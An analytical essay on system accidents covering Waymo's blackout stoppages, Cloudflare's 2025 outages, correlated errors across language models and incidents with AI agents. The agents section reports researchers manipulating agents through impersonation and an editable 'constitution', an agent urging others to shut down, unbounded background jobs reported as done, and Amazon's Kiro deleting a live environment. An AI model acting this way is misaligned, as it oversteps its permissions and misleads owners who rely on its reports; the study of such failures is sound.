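Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That fits the evidence, but it separates management from software too sharply. The number of requests depended on how the software handled doubtful signals, and the length of each stop depended on how many people were available to answer, both of which Waymo could have changed.

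The two cases need different tests. In Tempe, the labels and the rules for using them interacted inside one vehicle, so Uber could have found the problem with a single car, a bicycle and a dummy. In San Francisco, each car could have passed such a test at a dark signal, because a single request would have received a prompt answer. To find the problem, Waymo would have had to simulate hundreds of cars sending requests at the same time and count how many stopped in the road.

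The coupling also differed. The Tempe car had 1.2 seconds between recognising an emergency and hitting the woman. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, and then nearly another hour before it suspended the service. If it had foreseen the surge, it could have used that time to add staff or withdraw cars.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information, so they send fewer requests. These changes directly address what happened in December. But the regional marker is a new common-mode connection, since a wrong marker would give every car in the area false information. The cars also still share the remote service, and something other than dark signals could cause another surge in requests.

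Beyond a repair, SFMTA therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. It points out that earthquakes and widespread power and communications failures are certain to happen. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that a company that mishandled a blackout could handle an earthquake.

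Waymo told the Commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making needed to address. This is hard to accept given how the hotline had performed before. On 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, dispatchers called it five times in one afternoon and evening without getting an effective response, and SFMTA reports that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

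## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025: a learned model's input file

The outage across much of the web on 18 November 2025 involved a learned model that Cloudflare uses to tell automated visitors from human ones. The fault was in the file that lists the model's inputs. Unlike the crash in Tempe, which depended on how a learned component classified a woman in the road, the outage did not involve a wrong prediction.

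Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and delivering pages. About 20 per cent of all websites use it, according to *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (Privacy Guides, 2025). On 18 November 2025, many people who tried to reach those sites got an error page, on and off for about three hours. Most of the evidence comes from Cloudflare itself, beginning with its chief executive's account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). ThousandEyes (2025), which measures internet services from outside, also saw server errors rather than broken network connections.

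### From a permission to a crash

The model gives every request a score, which website owners can use to block bots. Its inputs, called features, are traits of the request. Every five minutes, a database query built a new file listing the features, and Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network. The company wanted fast updates because bots change their tactics quickly.

The query got its list by retrieving the names of all the columns in a particular table. The database is spread over many machines. One section presents the table as a whole, and another contains the pieces stored on each machine. The query did not specify a section, because the database had previously listed only the first section's columns.

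At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions so that users could see the columns in both sections. They wanted to stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The feature query then returned the same column names more than once, so the file contained duplicate rows.

The core proxy, the program that carries customers' traffic, reserves memory for the features in advance to save time. It had room for 200, and the model used about 60. The file with the duplicates exceeded the limit. The loading code detected this and returned an error, but the next step had no code to handle an error, so the program crashed. This defect had done no harm while the files stayed under the limit.

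Prince does not fully explain the numbers. Sixty features listed twice make 120, well under 200. The table may have had more than 100 columns, of which the model used only some, or the query may have returned more than one extra copy.

The core proxy was a common-mode connection for much of what Cloudflare sells. Its failure disrupted a data store called Workers KV and a service that companies use to log their staff in. It also prevented most customers from logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings. Debugging tools slowed page loads too, because they automatically added information to each unexpected error, which used a lot of processing power.

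### Why the engineers suspected an attack

The permission change reached the database's machines gradually. The query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated machine and a good one otherwise. The whole network could therefore fail, recover five minutes later and fail again. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the engineers first suspected that someone was flooding the network with traffic.

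The alternation would also have made it hard to test a remedy. If half the machines had been updated, a useless remedy tried during a failure would have been followed by a recovery at the next file half the time. Once all the machines had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became steady.

Cloudflare's status page went down at about the same time, by coincidence. The company hosts the page entirely outside its own network so that customers can read it during an outage. Because the two systems were unconnected, an attack seemed a likely explanation for both failing at once. Cloudflare had also seen a recent series of very large attacks.

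The first visible symptom also appeared away from the fault. Workers KV was responding badly, so engineers spent the first hour and a half trying to restore it by redirecting and limiting its traffic, according to the timeline in Prince's account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers (the account's opening gives 11:20) |
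| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and the staff login service switch to an older version of the core proxy, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | An earlier, good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

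In a later post, Cloudflare said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, perhaps not counting the periods of recovery. After 14:30, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of another hour.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its core proxy, and only the new version crashed. The old version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots would have turned away many real visitors. This problem was less obvious than the error pages on other customers' sites, because a score of zero looks like an ordinary result. In this respect, the score resembled the misleading relief-valve light at Three Mile Island.

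### What a learned component depends on

Ten years before the outage, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They applied the programmers' idea of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later, to machine learning. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code. Much of the rest moves data in and out.

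Ordinary programming tools can list the code that a program depends on, but tools that did the same for data were much rarer. At Cloudflare, the feature file depended on a database's permissions, and a programmer could not have learned this from reading the model. Sculley and colleagues also recommended making basic facts about a configuration easy to check automatically, and their first example was the number of features. Such a check could have stopped Cloudflare's file before it left the database.

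"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes several ways in which learned components create unexpected connections. One is entanglement, which the paper summarises as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two equally accurate thermometers, so it weights them equally. If the first thermometer's typical error doubles, retraining will shift the weights to about one-fifth and four-fifths. The second thermometer hasn't changed, but if it later reads 10 degrees too high, the estimate will be about 8 degrees too high instead of 5.

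Correcting a model's input data can make its predictions worse. A model trained on readings from a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high learns to compensate for the error, and it will keep compensating after the thermometer is repaired unless someone retrains it.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. Suppose a shop's fraud model records a score for every order, and the delivery team starts holding back orders that score above 80. The maintainers later change the scale, so that honest orders typically score 85 instead of 60, and adjust their own threshold to match. They don't know about the delivery team's threshold, which stays at 80, so honest orders pile up in the warehouse.

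In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. If the first begins to show cheaper cameras, shoppers may click on more reviews about price, so the second learns to put those reviews at the top. People who read them choose cheap cameras, and the first system learns to show more cheap cameras. Neither system receives data directly from the other, so a diagram of the software would not show the loop.

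The feature query in the Cloudflare outage resembles an undeclared consumer, although it used the output of a database rather than a model. The engineers who changed what the database returned apparently did not realise that the query relied on it. Entanglement and feedback loops played no evident part in the outage.

### How often the machinery around a model fails

Recent incident studies mostly back the emphasis on supporting machinery. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, contains the closest match to Cloudflare's fault. Among the serious incidents, infrastructure caused 27.2 per cent, configuration 24.5 per cent and code bugs 21.5 per cent. The last group includes failures to check the data that a model needs, which made up 6.7 per cent of the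 total. In one case, an upload service accepted a badly formatted data set and passed it on, and a customer's attempt to adapt a model then failed.

The main symptom in 14.5 per cent of the incidents was invalid output, such as a poor answer or a malfunctioning content filter. Faulty processors can make a well-trained model produce gibberish, so a poor answer does not necessarily mean that the model learned badly.

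Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents, also at Microsoft, from April to June 2025. They attributed about 60 per cent to the software that runs the models, often because requests took too long or resources ran out, and about 16 per cent to model configuration. Outside the big cloud companies, *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and found that the main difficulties came from the computing environment, configuration and deployment rather than from flaws in the models.

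These figures probably undercount quiet failures, because an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it. People, rather than automatic monitors, found 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents in Chen and colleagues' study, compared with 13.7 per cent for other cloud services. Many of the AI services were still under development, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components. In 51 per cent of them, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a different model from the one that processed the queries. The search still returned documents, but they were irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent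 answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

The sample cannot show how common such failures are, because Paul and Nandy chose only systems with several AI components, and 53 of the incidents came from a small number of organisations. Some details also look unreliable. For example, Paul and Nandy report that a comparison failed because 0.85 had become 0.85000000000000001, but computers normally store these as the same number. Still, the long delay before detection is plausible, because a monitor that checks only whether each part is running cannot detect a wrong answer.

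### Could an ordinary file have done the same?

A critic could fairly object that the outage had little to do with machine learning. A list of blocked addresses could also have outgrown a size limit, and the same unhandled error would have crashed the proxy. Cloudflare provided the best evidence for this objection 17 days later, on 5 December 2025.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers against a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule. They had never used the switch on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule correctly but then tried to read the result the rule would have produced, found nothing and failed. For 25 minutes, the failure affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent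 of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug was many years old and involved no learned component.

In the December 5 outage, only the old version of the proxy failed. The kill switch's involvement is also awkward, because Cloudflare's first list of remedies after the November outage included more global kill switches. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends them, on the grounds that every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and engineers then need ways to change it while it is running.

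The December outage shows that this kind of failure can happen without a learned model, but the model did make the November failure more likely. It needed a long list of inputs drawn from a database, so it depended on how that database described its tables. It also needed frequent updates, so a program wrote the file every five minutes and nobody read it before release. A person editing a short configuration file would probably have noticed that every line appeared twice.

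A frequently updated list of blocked addresses would have had some of the same weaknesses, so the model's input file differs from it only in degree. The file existed and changed so often because of the model, but ordinary programming and release decisions allowed a bad file to stop the traffic.

### Slower releases and safer failures

In both outages, a change reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that the company released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing groups of customers, but had not released configuration changes this way. The plan also identifies two places where better error handling would probably have spared customers in November. The proxy could have fallen back on a safe set of default features, or let traffic through when the bot module failed.

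Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. Most configuration changes now go out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. If a new feature file is unreadable, the proxy keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through. The company also banned the programming shortcut behind the November crash, except in tests and a few build files. During the outages, its security systems had kept some engineers from the tools they needed, so the company created emergency access to 18 important services and practised the procedure with more than 200 staff.

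The company says that this work would have prevented both outages. The claim is convincing for the November crash, because either the gradual release or the new error handling would probably have protected most customers. It is less certain for the zero scores on the old proxy, which produced no error messages, so a release system that monitored only errors could have approved the bad file. The system would also need to monitor the scores themselves, in line with Sculley and colleagues' recommendation to compare a model's predictions with what actually happens.

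Letting traffic through is also risky, because attackers who found a way to trigger the failure could switch off the bot protection. Cloudflare therefore decides case by case whether a failed service should let traffic through or block it. Keeping an old file is safer at first, but the file becomes less useful as bots change, even though everything still appears to work. Somebody has to notice that the updates have stopped, and some teams in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) already check their models' input tables for this.

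## Language-model agents, 2025 and 2026: shared models and open-ended connections

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files or a command line, over many steps. Cloudflare's engineers could list all of the about 60 inputs to their bot model, but nobody can make such a list for an agent. It may read a stranger's email, a web page or another agent's message, and any of these texts can change what it does next.

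### How agents create new connections

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. It can therefore mistake the contents of an email for an instruction, whereas an ordinary email program only displays them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) consider this vulnerability a structural feature of such agents, not a bug that engineers can fix.

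An agent's tools determine which systems a text it reads can affect. In ordinary software, a message in one system affects another only if a programmer has linked them. If an agent can use ten systems, such as email, a calendar and a database, something it reads in any one of them can lead it to act on any of the other nine, which makes 90 possible routes. Most of these routes will never matter, like most of the two million pairs of parameters at Milford Haven, but no diagram of the system shows the ones that do.

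Many agents also keep notes and reread them, so a text can affect tasks days later. Shapira and colleagues describe how a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for a chat server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. The document was then a common-mode connection, because one edit to it could affect both agents.

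### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access and could rewrite its own operating instructions. The agents handled email and talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

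One line of experiments began after an owner panicked and took down one of two agents that seemed to be answering each other endlessly. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop.

In the first test, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and Ash correctly stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to record the time of each check in the same file that it was monitoring. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, which put a permanent load on the owner's machine, and reported that the setup was complete.

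The loop that lasted began when Ash and another agent, Flux, were told to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Each instruction is harmless by itself, but together they create an exchange with no stopping point, because every reply contains a question that calls for another reply. The exchange went on for at least nine days. The agents began designing a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

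By the time of writing, the loop had used about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), or roughly 45,000 words of English. The harm was slight, and the coupling was loose because the owner could have stopped the agents at any time. But a loop between agents that move money or change servers could do much more damage in nine days.

After a request to compare notes, Flux mistook its own earlier messages in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with this twin. Ash correctly described the mistake but did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion on its own after about six minutes. The interaction was complex in Perrow's sense because the shared channel, meant to carry messages between agents, unexpectedly fed an agent's output back to it.

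### Two agents with the same way of checking

In another test, a researcher posing as Doug and Mira's owner emailed them, claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly refused to cooperate. But they confirmed their decision by messaging the owner on Discord, where he replied that he was still himself, and an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer.

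The two agents then compared their conclusions, and one called the result "good redundancy". Shapira and colleagues point out that the agents' agreement reinforced a flaw they shared. Two checks that rely on the same account are hardly better than one. The first officer of Lion Air 610 had a similar problem when he asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, because the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own equipment.

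Connections between agents can also correct mistakes, since agents that share a model don't always make the same ones. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, who ran on the same model, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed to be more cautious.

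### From provocation to ordinary use

Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that can happen, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. They describe eleven such cases, along with five that did not go as they had expected. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and the counts can't be used to do so because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt.

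The impersonations and the altered constitution required someone who wanted to deceive the agents, so their frequency in ordinary use would depend on how many people try. The imaginary twin generalizes better to ordinary use because it needed only a friendly request and a shared channel. The nine-day loop falls between these cases. A researcher chose the instructions to create it, but two colleagues could create the same loop by accident if each told an agent to answer every message promptly.

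The software was also at an early stage. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually waited for people to tell them what to do. Better software might remove some of the failures, but it would also make agents more active when nobody is watching, so a loop could start more easily.

### How often coordination fails

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents working on ordinary tasks such as programming and mathematics. They collected 1,642 traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building such teams. Experts helped to define 14 kinds of failure by closely analysing 150 traces, and a language model then labelled a larger set of traces.

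The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. System design accounted for 44.2 per cent of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3 per cent, and poor checking of the finished work for 23.5 per cent. *ToMAS* (2026), which builds on this work, describes misalignment between agents as a failure to track or respond correctly to what other agents know, intend or are responsible for.

Nearly a third of the failures came from coordination, though that share depends on how failures are grouped. If a designer gives two agents overlapping roles and they misunderstand each other, the failure could reasonably be classed as either system design or misalignment. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of their own, so coordination could cause a larger share of a smaller number of failures.

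*ToMAS* suggests that coordination may limit such teams more than the models' ability does. It cites studies in which simpler methods, such as asking a single model several times and keeping the best answer, generally did better for the same money and computing power.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the communication failures that occur as agents deliberate over several rounds. It excludes successful runs, so its results can't show how often seeing another agent's answer prevented a mistake. Perrow made the same complaint about investigators who visit only the plants that have had accidents.

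### The model as a common-mode connection

A company can run hundreds of agents on one language model. A flaw in that model then affects all of them, and a fault in the service that supplies it may as well. When a researcher asked the agent Quinn about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the model provider's service repeatedly cut off the reply with an unknown error. Other agents using the same service would probably have had the same problem. A new version of the model can also change how a team of agents behaves, so *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises retesting any updated agent.

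The natural remedy is to use models from different companies, much as N-version programming uses different teams of programmers. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

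| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A backup model chosen for its accuracy is therefore more likely to share the errors of an accurate main model.

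Random choice may be the wrong comparison, though, because some questions have one especially plausible wrong answer, and two models that choose it don't necessarily share a flaw. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. Across all 703 pairs of the 38 models, agreement still exceeded chance, by roughly 14 per cent of the largest possible excess. Part of this excess may remain because some questions are hard for every model.

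Tieman and Markou also found a way to pick better pairs of models. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' writing shared, apart from how often each character appeared. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs.

When someone uses a second model to check the first, an error that both models make goes undetected, whether they learned it from the same web pages or both chose the same plausible but wrong answer.

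### Why more models may add little

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Asking one model the same question many times averaged out its random variation but not its consistent error on that question. These consistent errors correlated strongly between models, at about 0.65 after the researchers reduced the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, and none of the thousands of mixed teams significantly outperformed the best single-model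 team.

Under a standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents that ran on the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. As a group, the agents did no better than one alone.

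Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in their errors, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But forecasting exaggerates the problem, because two sound forecasters can make identical errors through bad luck, as when both give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen.

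### When one model checks another's work

In an invented example, one model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 200 wrong. A better model, acting as a checker, answers the same questions, gets 100 wrong, and approves every answer that matches its own. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 20 questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 7, which the checker would approve. Now suppose that half of the checker's mistakes fall on questions that the first model also got wrong, and that the two give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, as on HELM. The checker would then approve 30 wrong answers.

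The checker still catches 170 of the 200 errors, so the check is worth having. But a manager who assumed independence would expect only about a quarter as many undetected errors as there are. In the beta-factor model, β is higher than it appears. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

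Checking real work may be less vulnerable to shared errors than marking multiple-choice questions, because there are more ways to be wrong. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that a language model had written. One review by that model and one by a different company's model together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer. Song also could not verify the records of the original model's reviews and had to leave out one set of them.

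*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Models from three companies each missed different planted defects, so together they found them all. But people can plant only defects they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than a mistake that both the writer and the reviewer tend to make. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which models wrote software tests that reflected the models' own typical errors and neglected those that human programmers make.

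These results differ because voting and reviewing use a group differently. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted. In a review, one good reviewer out of three is enough, because the reviewer can point to a real defect and a person or a test can then confirm it. However, people also have to spend time on false alarms.

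Voting can still help when the alternative is a single program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three programs written by agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if the models failed independently. Programs written by Knight and Leveson's students had shown the same pattern 40 years earlier.

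### The outages at Amazon

In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The outage mainly affected China. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) adds that it disrupted a service customers use to manage their costs.

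Amazon blamed user error, calling the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to PC Gamer, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". But The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review their changes. Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems.

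Both explanations can be true. The permissions determined how much damage a bad decision could do, and the agent made the decision. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but most engineers who wanted a small change would have looked for a less drastic way to make it. Access rules that work well for people may therefore be too loose for an agent, because people's own judgment also limits what they do. The outage is still a poor example of a system accident, since anyone could predict that deleting a live system would interrupt it.

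Amazon's online shop also had several outages, and the Financial Times linked some of them to AI-written code. Amazon denied that any of them involved AI-written code and said that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. It said that the outages were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that the real cause was a system that let one team's mistake spread too far.

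The wiki page is the better example of an open-ended connection. Its writers presumably expected colleagues to read it and notice that it was old. An AI tool instead presented it as current advice, and this affected a live shop. Like the feature query at Cloudflare, the tool depended on something whose maintainers may not have known about the dependency. The evidence for both sets of outages is thin, because it comes mostly from anonymous sources and a company that sells AI tools.

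### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want agents to repair outages as well as write code. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, proposes that agents respond to alerts first, fix what they can, and call a person only for a new kind of problem. This is attractive because many alerts are routine and arrive at night. Microsoft's plans after its November outage are more modest, with agents helping engineers analyse data.

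Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that some teams will adopt Tane's proposal and that the agents will often succeed, but he worries about the incidents they can't handle. To be useful, the agents need permission to change the system without asking. Faced with an unfamiliar fault, they may try one repair after another and make the problem worse before anyone calls an engineer. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the effects of the attempted repairs, and the behaviour of agents that may still be making changes.

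Tane's proposal depends on agents recognising when a problem is beyond them. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not do this reliably, though these were early-stage general-purpose assistants, and an agent built for this work might do better. People find it hard too. The operators at Three Mile Island had an explanation for what they saw, and it took a newcomer to question it.

Letting agents only advise would prevent them from making harmful changes directly but would not remove the risk. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) imagines an agent that summarises the records of an incident and leaves out an odd detail an experienced engineer would have noticed. The agent confidently diagnoses a common fault, and the engineer applies the wrong repair. Newer engineers are especially exposed because they have always relied on the agent and never learned the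 system well enough to doubt it. The scenario is hypothetical, and Allspaw offers no data on how often it happens, but the bad advice from Amazon's wiki suggests that it is realistic.

An agent responding to a failure may also share a common-mode connection with the system it is supposed to repair. If the agent runs on the same model that wrote the faulty code, it may miss the fault for the same reason the model introduced it. If the agent reaches its model through the network that has failed, it can't respond.

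In Hochstein's scenario, engineers also take longer to find the cause. If an agent has tried six repairs without success, the engineers have seven things to consider, the original fault and the six changes, and 21 pairs that might be interacting. A complete record of the agent's actions would help, but the engineers would have to read it during the outage.

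## Can such accidents be foreseen or prevented?

Hochstein expects agents sent to repair outages to make some of them worse. Perrow made the much stronger claim that complex, tightly coupled systems would sooner or later have a system accident, however hard people tried to prevent one.

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so any part can fail, including the safeguards.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer, procedure or training course anticipated. The combination will defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators.
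3. In a tightly coupled system, the failures will spread before anyone works out what is happening.
4. Reorganising the staff does not solve the problem, because complexity calls for decentralised control and tight coupling calls for centralised control.
5. Adding safety devices does not solve it either, because they bring complexity of their own.
6. Therefore, a complex and tightly coupled system will eventually have a system accident.

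Perrow's advice to abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous systems relies on both the claim that accidents are inevitable and the judgement that the systems' benefits are not worth the catastrophes they could cause. Someone could accept the claim and still want nuclear plants for their electricity.

Central and local control are hard to reconcile. At Three Mile Island, a fixed rule from outside the control room, never to cut back the injection during a leak, would probably have protected the core. But it took someone on the spot to guess that the relief valve was open. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that risky systems are usually too centralised because designers and managers prefer central control, though he grants that quick central responses have advantages.

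"Inevitable" applies to a design rather than to a whole technology. *Accidents, Normal* mentions that Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. It also says that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants might do the same. So on Perrow's argument, trying harder will not prevent system accidents, but a different design might.

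### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied to Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Their examples were two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, lists what the researchers thought these organisations had in common, including technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from problems.

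The high-reliability researchers also had an answer to the conflict over control. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain it, an organisation can centralise its goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. If everyone on an aircraft carrier's deck has practised the same drills, a junior sailor can call off a landing without asking an officer and still do what the officer would have wanted.

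This is a good answer, and Perrow's premise is too strong as a general claim, but shared training helps only in situations that the trainers understood. The crew at Three Mile Island also shared a goal and the same training, which had taught them to cut back the cooling water.

Dulac and colleagues object that neither aircraft carriers nor air traffic control are very complex or tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another, and controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next in a limited, fixed way. Wide gaps between aircraft give a controller time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity. On this reading,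 the good safety records of carriers and air traffic control support Perrow's theory.

Dulac and colleagues also doubt that other organisations could copy the carriers. In peacetime, the whole purpose of carrier operations is to get aircraft on and off the deck safely, so few other goals compete with safety. NASA flew the space shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing a flight despite an unresolved problem, and the shuttle had just over 4,000 parts in the most critical categories. NASA could hardly have flown it if it had waited for the nearly complete knowledge that La Porte and Consolini describe.

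Even the good records depend partly on how "highly reliable" is defined. Roberts called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues point out that most dangerous work could go wrong at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant with a fatal accident every day might still qualify. They add that the accident rate for carrier landings is rather high compared with many other risky activities.

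### Could a safety record count against Perrow?

The objection from Dulac and colleagues is also a problem for Perrow. If his defenders can reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no safety record can count against his theory. This is not a serious problem for air traffic control, because anyone can see the sectors and the gaps without looking at the accident figures. It is more serious for the rest of his chart, because Perrow admits in a footnote, quoted by Leveson and colleagues, that he may have placed some systems according to a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. He saw no way to avoid this "possible circularity" and suggested testing the scheme on systems he had not used.

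Leveson and colleagues find that Perrow's chart matches accident records poorly. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner, but commercial flying is remarkably safe, and when they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining is much lower on the chart and has historically been very dangerous. They also argue that Perrow should have classified designs, not industries. For example, he puts space missions among the tightly coupled systems, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs.

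Leveson and colleagues are right that designs within an industry can differ in risk. The 737 MAX was an unusually dangerous design in a very safe industry. Their comparison with accident records is weaker. Perrow predicted only system accidents, which he thought were a small minority of all accidents, so a mine that collapses for familiar reasons does not contradict him. They also count chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow considered fairly safe, but his chart lists chemical plants separately, near nuclear plants.

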